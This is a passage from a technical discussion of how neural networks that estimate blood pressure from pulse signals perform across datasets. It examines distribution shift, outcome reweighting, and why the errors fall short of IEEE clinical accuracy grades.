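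A noisy sensor adds some scatter to the shrunken predictions, so a constant guess isn't quite the worst case. If a network has learned the training conditional mean, only the distribution of outcomes has changed, and the quantities are normal, its mean squared error in deployment is

(1 − R²)² · E_dep[(y − μ)²] + R²(1 − R²) · Var_train(y),

where μ is the training mean. The first term is the error from shrinkage and the second is the scatter. An R² of 0 gives the constant guess. For these four datasets, no value of R² raises the RMSE more than about half a mmHg above the limits in the table.

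Target shift therefore can't account for the errors. The distribution of pulse signals at a given pressure, p(x | y), must have differed between the training data and the external datasets. Sensors and UCI come from the same family of intensive-care records as the MIMIC training set, so their patients and hospital equipment should be broadly similar. The preparation of the signals is a more likely cause. The external datasets had gone through a different preprocessing pipeline, and their segments last 5 seconds (2.1 in PPGBP) instead of 10. The VitalDB-trained networks received the same altered signals and coped better, so the MIMIC-trained networks may have relied on details that the other pipeline removed.

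Other studies have found similar changes between datasets. Potail and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on MIMIC lost nearly all their predictive power on PPGBP, and models trained on PPGBP did the same on MIMIC. Pulse features that correlated strongly with SBP in one dataset correlated weakly in the other. The signal can also change within one person. In a test of a commercial bracelet, the SD of the errors met the standard when people sat with the wrist at heart level, but it rose to about 10 mmHg when they lay down and 12.5 when they stood.

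Weights on the outcome can't repair such a change, but they cut the MIMIC-trained networks' errors by 10 mmHg on average. The two errors may have partly cancelled, as they did in the running example when the sensor at the clinic read too high. Separate training runs may also have produced networks that depended less on the altered details. Either way, the improvement isn't good evidence that the weights corrected the distribution of pressures. On PPGBP, two of the three MIMIC-trained networks got worse with weights, and one reached an error of 45.8.

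### How far the errors are from clinical use

The IEEE standard for cuffless blood pressure devices gives its lowest grade, D, to devices with an MAE above 7 mmHg, which makes them unsuitable for clinical use. Without calibration, the best errors in the main experiment were 12.2 mmHg on new patients within PulseDB and 9.8 mmHg on external data. Moulaeifard and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of individual readings would still earn an A or B, the two best grades. A device that could identify those readings would be much more useful, but nobody has yet shown how to do this from the pulse signal.

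Schrumpf and colleagues also cite a requirement that at least 85% of readings be within 10 mmHg of the reference, which none of their networks met. Tang and colleagues' network, which had several days of each person's history, came within 10 mmHg for 65% of SBP readings and 82% of DBP readings.

Even a device that met the limits on average error would read too low for patients with high blood pressure, and the shrinkage formula gives the amount. In a population like VitalDB's, with a mean SBP of 116 mmHg, a device needs an R² of 0.82 to reduce the SD of its errors to 8 mmHg. At that R², its predictions for patients with a true SBP of 170 mmHg would still average about 10 mmHg too low. At an R² of 0.3, roughly what the networks achieved on new patients, they would average about 38 mmHg too low.
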